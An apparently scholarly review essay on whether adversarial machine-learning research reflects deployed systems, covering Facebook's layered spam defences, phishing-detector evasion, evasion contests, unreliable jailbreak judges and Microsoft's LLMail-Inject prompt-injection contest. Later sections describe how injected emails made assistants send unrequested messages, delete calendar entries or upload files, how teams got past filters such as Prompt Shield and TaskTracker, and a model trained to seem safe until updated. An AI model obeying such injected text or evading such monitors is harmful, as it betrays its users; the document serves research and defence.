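One of the paper's reviewers objected to the description of the activity layer because a spammer uploading a picture does much the same thing as millions of other users. The reply was that a single spam post earns almost nothing, so a professional spammer has to post a great deal, and that volume stands out. A patient spammer who imitates a normal user might get past this layer, but few would find that worthwhile.

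The layers also share information. If an account looks suspicious at the access layer but the evidence is too weak to justify a block, the activity layer can allow that account fewer actions. After a layer classifies something as malicious, a separate component selects the response, which may be to ban the user, remove the post, show a puzzle that is hard for bots, or wait. The same post can therefore get different responses on different occasions.

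A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer of defense acted. Suppose a spammer posts an image and Facebook removes it. The spammer then posts an altered version that would fool the nudity classifier, but Facebook removes it too because the account has been posting too fast. The spammer sees the same result twice and may wrongly conclude that the alteration failed. An attack that improves an image by comparing the system's answers couldn't use these results, because they are identical.

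Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when the people subject to it may not know whether, when, or why it reacted. Like the obfuscated gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described, invisibility makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing any. Facebook's system differs in that three of its layers check for signs of abuse that altering the image doesn't hide. However, the description doesn't show how well the layers work, and Apruzzese and colleagues warn that a complicated system isn't necessarily robust.

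### Threat models for whole systems

Threat models in this field usually describe the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy in relation to a model. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to extend all four to the system. Applied to the spammer, the change might look like this:

| Element | Threat model for the classifier | Threat model for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The classifier labels the image harmless | The post stays up long enough for people to click the link |
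| Knowledge | The classifier's parameters, or nothing | What the attacker knows about each layer and how the layers interact |
| Capabilities | Submit any image and read the score | Post from accounts that the attacker must first obtain, and see only an ambiguous response |
| Strategy | Change the pixels | Change the pixels, post more slowly, steal older accounts, or combine these |

A paper should let its attacker feed arbitrary inputs to the model only if the real system allows it. It should also specify the output the attacker sees, because a full list of scores reveals far more than a final decision.

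Attackers can also have goals beyond misclassification. In one of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, researchers made real autonomous cars stop for "phantom" human figures that had no depth. The cars' developers had given priority to human silhouettes, so the system responded as designed and the attack still succeeded. A test that only counted the model's errors would have missed this attack. Other attacks bypass the model's inputs by inducing faults in the hardware or tampering with the source code used to build the model.

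The paper also recommends replacing "white-box" and "black-box" with perfect, limited or zero knowledge of a named component. The existing terms cause confusion. One paper's "grey-box" attacker, who knows almost everything except the training data, matches another paper's "white-box" attacker. A third paper describes its attacker as having both "no access" and "API access" to the target model in the same sentence.

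Such vagueness can distort results. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2024), a review of attacks on image classifiers, found that attack and defence papers had long neglected what the attacker knows. Its comparisons confirmed that information about the target model disproportionately affects how well attacks perform. A reader who misunderstands what a paper means by "black-box" may therefore badly misjudge the attack.

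Some later work has adopted the wider view. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) separates attacks on a vehicle's system from the attacks on models that earlier surveys covered. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's attack-testing team, recommends trying simple techniques first and combining weaknesses across a system. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues in support, so it isn't fully independent evidence, but its recommendations also draw on the team's experience with a hundred products.

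### Phishing pages that confused a detector

To learn what attackers do to get past whole systems, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Such attacks may be rare, or victims may seldom notice or report them.

So the researchers turned to a leading cybersecurity company, which the paper doesn't name. The company ran a detector for phishing pages, which imitate well-known sites to steal passwords. The detector combined several image classifiers for separate tasks, such as recognising logos and finding login forms, and gave each page a confidence score. It sent pages with inconclusive scores to a human analyst.

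The study covered the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two authors independently reviewed screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and met regularly to settle differences. They stopped after finding 100 candidates in about 4,600 pages. The detector was uncertain about the pages they discarded for other reasons, such as a new logo missing from its training data.

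The 100 candidates used simple tricks. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it. Others stretched the logo, replaced it or left it out, and six pages showed neither a logo nor a company name. Some misspelled words that the detector might look for, as in "Passwrd". The counts add up to 147, so some pages used more than one trick. Many of the tricks interfere with software that reads text in images, and phishers have used them for decades.

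The authors admit that nobody can be certain how a page was made without asking the attacker. A blurred logo could come from an algorithm that follows a gradient or from a person who tried a blur that worked. They still think gradients are unlikely, because simple methods worked and attackers would have little reason to choose more demanding ones. This inference about motive is sensible, but they did not observe any attacker at work.

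Another limitation is that the study covered only pages that left the detector uncertain. A really successful attack would make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so the page would never have reached an analyst or entered the sample. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks trouble a commercial detector, but it does little to rule out the use of more sophisticated attacks.

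### Two evasion contests

Contests allow a closer look at attackers, because the organisers know who took part and when they submitted. In the 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, each contestant received ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Contestants had to change each page's code so that it looked the same in a browser but every detector gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. They couldn't inspect the detectors, but they could submit pages and see the probabilities.

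Each of the ten pages went to all seven detectors, so submitting them all used 70 queries. A page earned one point for each detector it evaded, so a perfect score was 70. Ties went to the team that had sent the fewest queries. The contest ran for 42 days with a public leaderboard, and four teams achieved perfect scores.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
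| First | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 | Two scientists from Kaspersky, a security company |
| Second | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 | Not described |
| Third | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 | One person |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 17 | By day 42 | Not described; probably used automation |

Research papers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it sends. By that measure, the winners were 47% more efficient than the third-place contestant and 97% more efficient than the fourth-place team. Apruzzese and colleagues think this is misleading. The third-place contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days, while the winning pair finished on day 42. If everyone worked from the start, the winners spent 84 person-days to the third-place contestant's 12, which is seven times as much work (Apruzzese and colleagues report eight) for about half the queries. The fourth-place team sent by far the most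 queries but probably put in little human effort, since a program could send them.

The comparison between first and third place depends on when the winners began, which the paper could not establish. The winners wrote that they had considered building a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries. As they "started working on the competition", they noticed that the leader already had a perfect score with 343 queries, so they chose a method that needed fewer. But the leader reached that score on day 41, and the winners had made their first submission on day 31. Their second came seven hours after the leader's last and contained nine pages that evaded every detector. The paper calls it hard to believe that the winners started only then, but acknowledges that this is uncertain.

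If we count from first to last submission instead, the winners took 11 days each, or 22 person-days, and the third-place contestant took seven, which lowers the ratio to about three. If the winners began on day 41, they may have needed less time than the third-place contestant as well as fewer queries, and the comparison would no longer support the argument. All these figures are in calendar days because nobody recorded hours of work.

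The argument doesn't depend on an exact figure, because the leader board clearly influenced how contestants worked. Once the third-place contestant had posted a perfect score with 608 queries, everyone else knew they had to use fewer to win. The winners say they gave up a method that needed many queries for this reason and relied on their expertise in web page code instead. A phisher facing the same detectors without a leader board might have preferred to let a program send 10,000 queries.

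The number of queries an attack makes matters when the defender monitors them. Facebook's automation layer might well stop a program that sent thousands of queries in quick succession. Researchers can therefore infer something about how conspicuous an attack is from its query count, but little about the time and skill it took.

A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar had viewed query counts more favorably. Its conclusions on measuring the difficulty of attacks appear in *Security of Machine Learning*, the seminar's report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues. The group, which included Carlini, Freeman and Roundy, agreed that the average or median number of queries would be useful in most situations. It advised against using other costs unless absolutely necessary, because they are hard to quantify. Later that year, Freeman and Roundy co-authored the paper that warns against relying on query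 counts alone. The two positions are compatible if query counts are used to compare automated attacks with one another, but query counts are not a sound way to compare a script with an expert using a text editor.

The 2020 contest concerned malware and had two phases. In the first, contestants submitted detectors, which had to catch at least 90% of malicious programs, wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless ones and return a result within five seconds. In the second, attackers received 50 malicious programs and could change them in any way that preserved their harmful behaviour. They could send programs to the detectors and see the scores, but had no other access to the detectors.

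The winning detector was a small system that combined known malware signatures, a learned model, and a layer designed to counter attackers who adapt their programs by querying the detector. It stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the attack phase. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their programs past every detector, including this one, mainly by embedding each malicious program inside another program. They noted that complex techniques existed but that known, simple ones had been enough.

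This result supports Apruzzese and colleagues on simple attacks, but also Carlini's insistence on looking for the strongest attack. The 77% figure is an average across all entrants, and the detector stopped none of the best entrant's attacks. The detector's additional components, including one intended for adaptive attackers, didn't help against an approach its designers hadn't prepared for.

### What the research had been testing

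To see how far published work reflected such systems, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the 1,549 papers in the proceedings of the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They selected 131 candidates by session, title and abstract, then narrowed these to the 88 that attacked or defended machine learning. Working in pairs, they answered the same 12 questions about each paper and discussed their answers.

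Of the 88 papers, 89% considered only deep learning, although companies also use simpler methods such as decision trees, some of which have no gradient for an attacker to follow. In their experiments, 63% used images, while only 5% tested malware, phishing or network intrusion detection. Nearly 80% attacked a model without building any of the pipeline around it.

Of the 88 papers from the three years, only 20% tested a real ML system, even under a generous definition that covered both commercial products and popular models with realistic uses, such as the object detector YOLO. None tested a deployed system that is invisible in the sense that Facebook's is.

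According to the review, each paper may be sound, and the problem lies in the collection as a whole. The review also found some improvement. Images appeared in over 75% of the papers from 2019 but only about half of those from 2021, as more researchers turned to audio, graphs and games. However, the share of papers that built more than a model did not rise. The review left out machine learning conferences, where many image defences first appear, and including them would probably have made the sample even more focused on models.

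Later counts cover related questions, but none repeats the count of real systems. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) found 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences at two of the same four conferences in 2023. Attacks made up 84% of the total, compared with 72% in the earlier review, although that review also included poisoning, model stealing and membership inference.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers that survey articles cite. The balance varies widely by topic. A 2025 survey of membership inference against language models cites 43 attack papers and eight defence papers, while one on jailbreak filters cites 35 and 58. These counts partly reflect each survey's scope, so they can't show a trend for the whole field.

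Gradient-based attacks are less dominant outside images. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed attacks on models that use tables of data, such as financial records, and found 23 gradient-free methods, 19 gradient-based ones, 15 that learn how to attack, and six hybrids. That fits the wish for methods that don't need a model's internals, but running a gradient-free attack on a public dataset doesn't test a deployed system.

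### What researchers ask of companies

Researchers have practical reasons for avoiding real systems, which Apruzzese and three other academics discussed in another working group at Dagstuhl. Biggio and colleagues report that the group thought testing a product without permission could expose researchers to legal trouble, while getting permission might take months and require a confidentiality agreement. The company might also update the product during the experiment.

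Attacking real systems also brings few academic rewards. Once the company fixes a weakness, nobody else can reproduce the attack or publish an improvement on it, so the paper attracts few citations. The group listed four papers on attacks against real systems, each with fewer than 60 citations in July 2022. Four papers are weak evidence, but researchers have a clear incentive to use a standard set of photographs instead, because it is free, never changes, and lets them compare new results with earlier ones.

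Researchers may learn less even from a successful attack if nobody inside the company helps to explain it. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack in which altered characters made Google Translate produce wrong translations. The researchers behind the attack couldn't tell from outside whether the fault lay in the model or in the software that prepared the text, and each would need a different fix.

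Researchers and practitioners can also misunderstand each other. In July 2022, Joshua Saxe, chief scientist at the AI division of the security company Sophos, wrote on Twitter that adversarial examples were not the company's first priority. He contrasted researchers' simple picture of a malware detector with the complex pipeline of a real one. His colleague Konstantin Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, a leading researcher on such attacks and another of the Dagstuhl organisers, replied that his group had never claimed to bypass a real antivirus pipeline and wanted to show that one type of model was insecure. Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides had a point. Berlin was thinking of mass attacks, while many papers describe a subtle attacker with a particular target.

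They don't expect companies to publish their systems. They ask for smaller things:

- High-level schematics, like the one of Facebook's four layers, so that academics can build more realistic pipelines.
- A way to contact the practitioners responsible for a system, which researchers often struggle to find.
- Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, with clear rules for dealing with researchers.
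- Staff time for handling researchers' requests.

Companies would get independent security assessments in return. Schematics are probably the easiest of the four to provide, and they would help researchers build more than a model, which is all that most papers were found to build. Researchers couldn't tell from schematics alone whether their imitation behaves like the original, so someone at the company would still need to check the results.

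None of these requests fully solves the problem of results that can no longer be reproduced once a company fixes its product. Biggio and colleagues mention one exception, when the vulnerable system remains publicly accessible. The Gmail study comes close to this because others can still test the published file-type model even if Gmail's defences change.

That study is also a good example of what the collaboration might produce. Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson from it, urging researchers to find real systems and develop attacks that cause a specific harm, instead of attacking imagined applications. They add that learned models are now built into tools that don't appear to use machine learning, which makes such systems harder to recognise from outside. Their own attack relied on adversarial machine learning, so realistic studies don't necessarily show that only crude attacks matter.

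Some of the cooperation behind the 2022 paper continued in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023). The team, from the University of Liechtenstein, Norton and Avast, investigated how people respond to evasive phishing pages. A page that fools a detector but looks fake to its intended victim is of little use to the attacker, so the threat model should also include the person who sees the page.

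### Whether a few company cases can represent the rest

The obvious objection is that companies chose what to reveal. The Facebook case is an insiders' description and gives no figures for how much abuse each layer stops or misses. The phishing study covers one company's detector for one month. Companies embarrassed by their defences are unlikely to volunteer them, and neither case can show what is typical.

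How much a representative sample matters depends on the claim. If papers assume that a spam detector is a single classifier that answers every query, one large counterexample is enough to show that the assumption can fail badly. Similarly, 100 confusing pages are enough to show that simple tricks can trouble a commercial detector.

Some of the evidence also doesn't depend on a company's choice. The 88 papers came from a search with stated criteria, and the review includes the answers recorded for every paper. The authors released the 100 phishing screenshots and the contest data, so others can check how they classified the pages and reconstructed the timeline. They didn't release the detector or the other 9,000 or so uncertain pages, so outsiders can't repeat the selection of the 100.

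A much larger measurement supports the view that attackers commonly evade detection without gradient-based attacks on a model. *CrawlPhish* analysed 112,005 phishing sites over 14 months in 2018 and 2019 and found that 35,067 of them (31%) used code in the visitor's browser to hinder automated checks. The share rose from 23% to 34% over the period. Such code can keep the harmful page from reaching a detector, and a threat model limited to the classifier would leave it out. But the study began with sites already known to be phishing, so it too would miss attacks that nobody had noticed.

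The objection is much stronger against claims about how often something happens. For example, the evidence doesn't establish that "real attackers don't compute gradients". Apruzzese and colleagues effectively concede this when they close by saying that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients but nobody can prove it yet. They call for better forensic methods to find out.

Later authors have sometimes relied too heavily on the claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, reports that Apruzzese and his co-authors found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It treats this as a further reason to avoid expensive defences against such attacks. There may be good reasons to avoid them, but a lack of evidence counts for less when investigators couldn't have recognised such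 an attack.

Companies could narrow this uncertainty without publishing their detectors. They could give researchers a random sample of everything a detector processed in a given month, including the pages it confidently passed, together with any later reports from victims. Researchers could then estimate how often evasion succeeds, even if they did not know how a particular page evaded the detector.

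## The case for academic work on open and measurable problems

Even generous access to a company's system helps researchers only if the system stays the same long enough to study. Companies that sell language models often change them, sometimes without announcing it. Leo Schwinn of the Technical University of Munich and his co-authors therefore want academics to spend less time on commercial products, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues want them to spend more.

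Attacks on a company's latest model draw attention, but Schwinn and colleagues argue that other researchers can rarely repeat them or compare them fairly. They propose that academics study simpler problems on open models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep, and that industry scale up whatever works. They fear that new defences will fail as those for image classifiers did, and they blame those earlier failures on researchers chasing good scores without rigorous standard tests.

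Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) make a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They go through six topics, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning and unlearning (making a model forget something), and argue that language models have made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

The two papers differ over what academics should do about it. Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for writing a paper, to find weaknesses in real products or to advance scientific understanding, and want each paper to state which one applies. Showing that a commercial model can produce harmful content may be worthwhile even if nobody can measure the harm precisely, as long as the danger is clear and immediate. They recommend small, formal problems only for the scientific work. They are also less hopeful about such problems, since resistance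 to tiny pixel changes, which is about as simple as a robustness problem gets, remains unsolved after a decade.

Their division seems the better rule. People who use a product have reason to care about its weaknesses, even if no one can repeat the attack next year. But showing that one attack is better than another requires a fair comparison, which is very difficult to make on commercial language models.

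### Attacks without limits and harm without a definition

For photographs, a limit on pixel changes keeps the correct label from changing. Jailbreaks don't need a similar limit, because an output such as bomb-making instructions is forbidden whatever the prompt. Researchers therefore usually let attackers write any prompt. Attackers have used role play, strings of gibberish and very long prompts, and some studies also let them retrain the model or remove parts of it.

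Attacks have no common budget, which makes them hard to compare. If an attack that holds a fifty-turn conversation succeeds more often than one that adds twenty words to a request, it may be a better attack or it may just have had a larger budget. An attack can also succeed in producing harmful text without revealing anything new about the model, as when the attacker asks it to repeat a harmful passage.

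Researchers could impose an artificial limit on attackers, such as a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues observe that the field has mostly avoided doing so, and they consider the defense that real attackers have no such limit. That is a good reason to leave attackers unrestricted when testing a product, but a poor one when comparing two methods.

Harm is no easier to define. A classifier that outputs "dog" for a cat is clearly wrong, whereas a reply about explosives could be dangerous, useless or limited to information freely available in a library. Early studies searched replies for particular phrases, and many scoring programs still count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. Rando and colleagues add that non-experts also struggle to judge harm, for example when deciding whether bomb instructions would work.

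Automatic attacks work by optimizing a score. On images, an attack can follow the gradient of the classifier's error. Automatic attacks on language models are weaker because text comes in discrete units that can't be adjusted slightly, and because no formula measures harm. These attacks have therefore often maximized a substitute, the probability that the model's response begins with something like "Sure, I can help you with that". *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* notes that models often begin this way and then don't give a harmful answer.

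Rando and colleagues conclude that human experts still find the strongest attacks, which fits the contest results in "The Attacker Moves Second". Automatic attacks may be catching up. *REPRO* (2026) reports success on all 50 test requests against every open and closed model it lists, but the test can't rank the models because the result is the same for all of them.

### How two judges produce two success rates

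Most studies use another language model, called a judge, to classify each output as harmful or harmless, because reading thousands of outputs by hand is slow and expensive. The choice of judge can affect the results more than the choice of attack.

In a hypothetical example, an attack produces 100 outputs, one for each of 100 requests. Careful human readers find 30 of them harmful and 70 harmless. Two research teams then score the same outputs with different judges.

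| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged, out of 30 | 27 | 18 |
| Harmless outputs flagged, out of 70 | 35 | 7 |
| Reported attack success rate | 62% | 25% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 44% | 72% |

The true rate is 30%. If one team published the 62% and another tested a new defence with Judge B, the defence would appear to cut attack success by more than half even if it had no effect.

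Repeated attempts make false flags much worse, because studies commonly count a request as broken if the judge flags any of the outputs. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, independently each time, and an attack collects 100 harmless outputs for one request. The chance of at least one false flag is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

The attack would then appear to succeed on about 63% of requests without ever having obtained anything harmful.

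*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Schwinn, Moritz Ladenburger, Tim Beyer and others, measured how judges perform on real attacks. The team ran five attacks on four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set. The attacks ranged from asking directly and sampling repeatedly to Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and picks the most harmful reply.

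An automated judge first selected the outputs it considered harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. By the paper's counts, they considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but its remark that higher scores were rarer fits the lower figure.)

The team then tested four other judges on a balanced set of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The accuracy of HarmBench's judge ranged from 45% on direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, to 58% on direct requests to a larger Google model. Changing the threshold for calling an output harmful didn't solve the problem. Combining judges didn't either, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong answer. *ADVERSA* (2026)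 uses a panel of three judges to show uncertainty, which is useful when the judges disagree, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

These errors can reverse a ranking. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks and the lowest after the team corrected for false flags. The correction multiplies the reported rate by the share of flags that are correct. In the invented example, it gives 27% for Judge A and 18% for Judge B. Both are below the true 30% because the correction removes false flags but doesn't add back the harmful outputs that a judge missed. The team can't tell from its labels how many the first judge missed, since nobody labelled the outputs it had passed as safe.

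The comparison with a coin flip needs some care for the same reason. The selection removed refusals and irrelevant text, which most attempts produce and which a judge would usually score correctly. Accuracy over all of an attack's outputs would probably be much higher. But a reported success rate depends on the flagged outputs, so errors in those matter most when comparing attacks.

"Harmful" in this study also means that the model was willing to help. The labellers ignored whether the instructions would work, so even the human labels don't measure how much an attacker would gain.

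Judges can also distort tests of defences. Rando and colleagues describe a defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge. This defence may score almost perfectly because the filter removes whatever the judge would have flagged, even though both miss the same harmful replies. If the judge is a closed model, an update can also change the scores of outputs that a team saved months earlier.

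### Products that change between tests

If an attack on a commercial chatbot works in March and fails in June, an outsider can't easily tell why. The company may have retrained the model, added a filter or blocked that particular attack. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers often test a whole system without knowing its parts or which version is running.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025), a study of a public hacking contest that Microsoft staff helped organise, provides a rare measurement of such a change. The researchers could run two versions of Prompt Shield, Microsoft's filter for prompt injection, on the same 25,323 attacks. The older version caught 60.4% and the newer one 67.8%, or about 1,900 more attacks. An outsider who tested one attack before the update and another after it might have attributed the difference in results to the attacks rather than the filter.

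Much larger changes are possible. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), researchers trained a small open model to appear safe until its next update. Its safety score on one standard set of harmful requests fell from 0.954 to 0.085 after a single step of further training on harmless material. Good answers before an update therefore can't guarantee good answers afterwards. Because the researchers made this model fragile on purpose, the result isn't an estimate of what happens when a company updates a product.

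*A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because companies update or retire them without notice. The team had also found that submitting harmful requests for judgement often led to account suspensions, which could interrupt an experiment halfway and bias its results.

### Smaller problems and models that stay put

Schwinn and colleagues propose public leaderboards, fixed open models, and benchmarks that each cover a single harm. They also propose that companies keep old versions of their models available through research interfaces.

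A single-harm benchmark avoids most of the argument over definitions if the harm has a clear test, but resistance to one harm may have little bearing on resistance to another. Schwinn's group has tried a related approach with ReliableBench, which consists of the 41 requests in its judge study that judges scored most accurately. Average accuracy rose to 70%, from 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures), so judges were still wrong about three times in ten. Selecting requests this way may also exclude subtler harms, which could be the ones that most need study.

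Open models solve the problem of silent changes, because a downloaded copy stays as it is. They also let researchers simplify the attack. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. With a copy of the model, researchers can alter those numbers directly and follow the gradient, much as they would with an image. This gives them a cleaner problem to study, although nobody can send such an input to an ordinary commercial chatbot.

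One result suggests that this kind of simplification can be useful. *Portrait de Leo Schwinn*, a page on the website of the Quebec AI institute Mila, includes the abstract of a paper in which Schwinn and others trained five models, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, to resist these numerical attacks. The models also became much more resistant to three attacks that use ordinary text, so solving an easier problem helped with a harder one, as the proposal requires. However, the three attacks were general-purpose, so by Carlini's standard the result is promising but does not yet show that the defence works.

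The group's *AdversariaLLM* (2025) is a shared toolbox for research on attacks against language models, and the judge study used attack programs from it. A leaderboard built on common tools would at least stop teams from comparing different versions of the same attack. Its judge's errors would still affect the scores, and teams would have a reason to find outputs that exploit those errors.

There has been less progress on research interfaces, which depend on companies. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to date-stamped versions of some models, but they also retire old ones, and outsiders can't verify that the surrounding filters have stayed the same. The access available by March 2026 was evidently not enough for the judge study, whose team still excluded closed models. The 2026 conference version of Rando and colleagues' paper still describes silent updates as a reason comparisons are nearly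 impossible.

Schwinn and colleagues promised to follow their February 2025 paper with a retrospective a year later, but Mila's publication list did not include one in July 2026. The list does include the judge study and another position paper, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, which argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable scoring make results hard to compare. Both continue the argument of the February 2025 paper, but neither tries to measure whether other academics have followed its advice.

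### An email assistant that anyone could attack

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest fell between a laboratory problem and a live product. The organisers built a simulated email assistant with realistic defences, told contestants how the defences worked, and published the attempts afterwards. They chose email because prompt injection through email had already worked against real products. Microsoft later reported such a weakness in its Copilot assistant.

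The contestant wrote one email. A simulated user then asked the assistant for something innocent, such as a summary of recent messages, and the assistant read the contestant's email along with others. The contestant won if the email made the assistant send a message that the user had not requested, with specified content, to a specified address. A program could check this exactly, so scoring needed no judge.

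There were four levels. In the first two, the assistant always read the malicious email, which was among two messages in one level and ten in the other. In the third, the email also had to be relevant enough for the assistant's search to find it. In the fourth, the email had to make the assistant look up a profit forecast in another message and send the forecast out.

Each level came with five defences:

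- Spotlighting marks the untrusted text and instructs the model not to follow instructions inside it.
- Prompt Shield classifies the text as an attack or not.
- A language model acting as a judge looks for injected instructions.
- TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, to detect whether its task has changed.
- The last option combined all four.

Using two models, Microsoft's open Phi-3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini, brought the number of combinations to 40. Contestants learned after each attempt which steps had worked, and failed attempts carried no penalty. They didn't know the exact name of the email tool, the wording of the assistant's instructions or the markers that Spotlighting used. In the terms used earlier, they were limited-knowledge attackers, though they knew a great deal about the system.

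The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, with 621 participants. The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase in March and April 2025, with another 218 participants. Altogether, the 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, of which 208,095 were distinct texts.

Less than 1% of the approximately 371,000 attempts in the main phase succeeded completely. Roughly 180,000 reached the assistant undetected, 7,200 of those made it use the email tool, and 3,000 got every detail right. Emails that controlled the model well also tended to be easier to detect. About 19% of the detected attempts triggered the tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones.

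The rate per attempt makes the assistant look safer than it was against a determined team. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted the share of teams that eventually beat each combination they tried. For the fourth level on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker | 44% |
| Language-model judge | 32% |
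| All combined | 17% |

About one team in six got past all the defenses. The judge also slowed attackers the most. Averaged over the levels, successful teams made 506 attempts before their first success against it, compared with 89 against Prompt Shield. The number of attempts varied widely, so a typical team may have needed far fewer.

In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had made several changes at once, including changing the filters and the assistant's instructions and adding a list that blocked close copies of earlier attacks, so it is impossible to tell from the result which change helped. The second phase also lasted only five weeks, compared with eight for the first.

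The researchers later ran several of the detectors over the successful tool calls from the main phase, and a combination of them caught 99.8%. This result is strong, but it covers only recorded attacks, few of which had been aimed at that exact combination.

Almost everything from the contest is public, including the code, the attempts and four defences (one of them the block list from the second phase). Microsoft withheld Prompt Shield but released its decision on every submission. Other researchers can recompute the published results but cannot test a new email against the complete system. Experiments with GPT-4o-mini depend on OpenAI continuing to offer it, while anyone with a copy of Phi-3 can keep using it.

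### How much carries over to other models

Small open models may behave differently from commercial products, which are usually larger, are trained differently and run behind filters. If findings from the small models don't carry over to those products, academics who follow Schwinn's advice could do careful work on models few people use.

Attacks written for one model work to some extent on others. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest emails unchanged on models that had not been targets. The emails succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 22.8% on GPT-5 and 32% on Meta-SecAlign. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded far more often on Meta-SecAlign.

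This isn't a clean test of transfer from open to closed models, because some of the emails came from work against GPT-4o-mini, a close relative of GPT-4o. The weakness carried over between models, but the success rates vary too much for one model's rate to predict another's.

The attacks also worked outside email. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a data-analysis task with access to an email tool, the original texts succeeded 37% of the time. Rewritten versions made it delete calendar entries 45% of the time and upload files to an attacker 28% of the time.

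An attack technique can remain useful after individual texts that use it stop working. The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks from the second phase into 12 families and write 500 new attacks. Of these, 90 (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) worked on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 had no chance to learn from its failures, so these figures are closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of what a persistent attacker could do.

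The contest also suggests that researchers should simplify the test of success but not the attacks, since a benchmark with an objective measure can still be far too easy. On earlier benchmarks for agents, attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time. Those benchmarks typically used between 100 and 1,000 attacks built from fixed templates, such as an instruction to ignore previous prompts. The contest kept the test of success just as simple but let hundreds of people write the attacks.

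A lack of capable open models would seriously hinder research on agents. Rando and colleagues wrote that few open models could use tools effectively, which limited reproducible tests of prompt injection. However, they based this on work from 2024, and researchers have since tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign as an agent.

The evidence is much thinner for defences. Failure on an open model disproves the claim that a defence protects that model, even if the defence works elsewhere. But a defence that works on an open model may or may not help a commercial product, and academics usually can't find out, because only the company can build it into the product and test the result. Schwinn and colleagues leave that step to industry. For academics to learn whether it worked, companies would have to report what they tried, including the defences that failed in their products.

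## The case that system safeguards often suffice

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, doubt that most companies would benefit from more robust models, a benefit that the views described so far mostly assume. Raff and Farris did the work at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and Benaroch is at Syracuse University. In the version published in 2025, they argue that most real applications may have no immediate need for models that resist attack. Often nobody has a good reason to attack the model, and where somebody does, a change elsewhere in the system may stop them more cheaply than a more robust model would.

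### What a robust model costs

Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a company pays for robustness every day, whether or not anyone attacks. Raff and colleagues turn this into a break-even calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, a robust one has accuracy $A-z$, and a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models are equally good when

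$$(1-p)(1-A)+p \;=\; 1-A+z, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z=pA.$$

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so its accuracy must be at least 94.05%.

Current methods lose much more accuracy than that. In an experiment in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a classifier for small photographs reached 93.07% accuracy with ordinary training and 82.60% with adversarial training. By the formula, attacks would have to make up about 11% of inputs before adversarial training was the better choice. But the adversarially trained model got only 52% right under a standard gradient attack. Using the measured accuracies instead of the assumed ones raises the threshold to about 17.5%, and counting the extra computation for training would raise it further.

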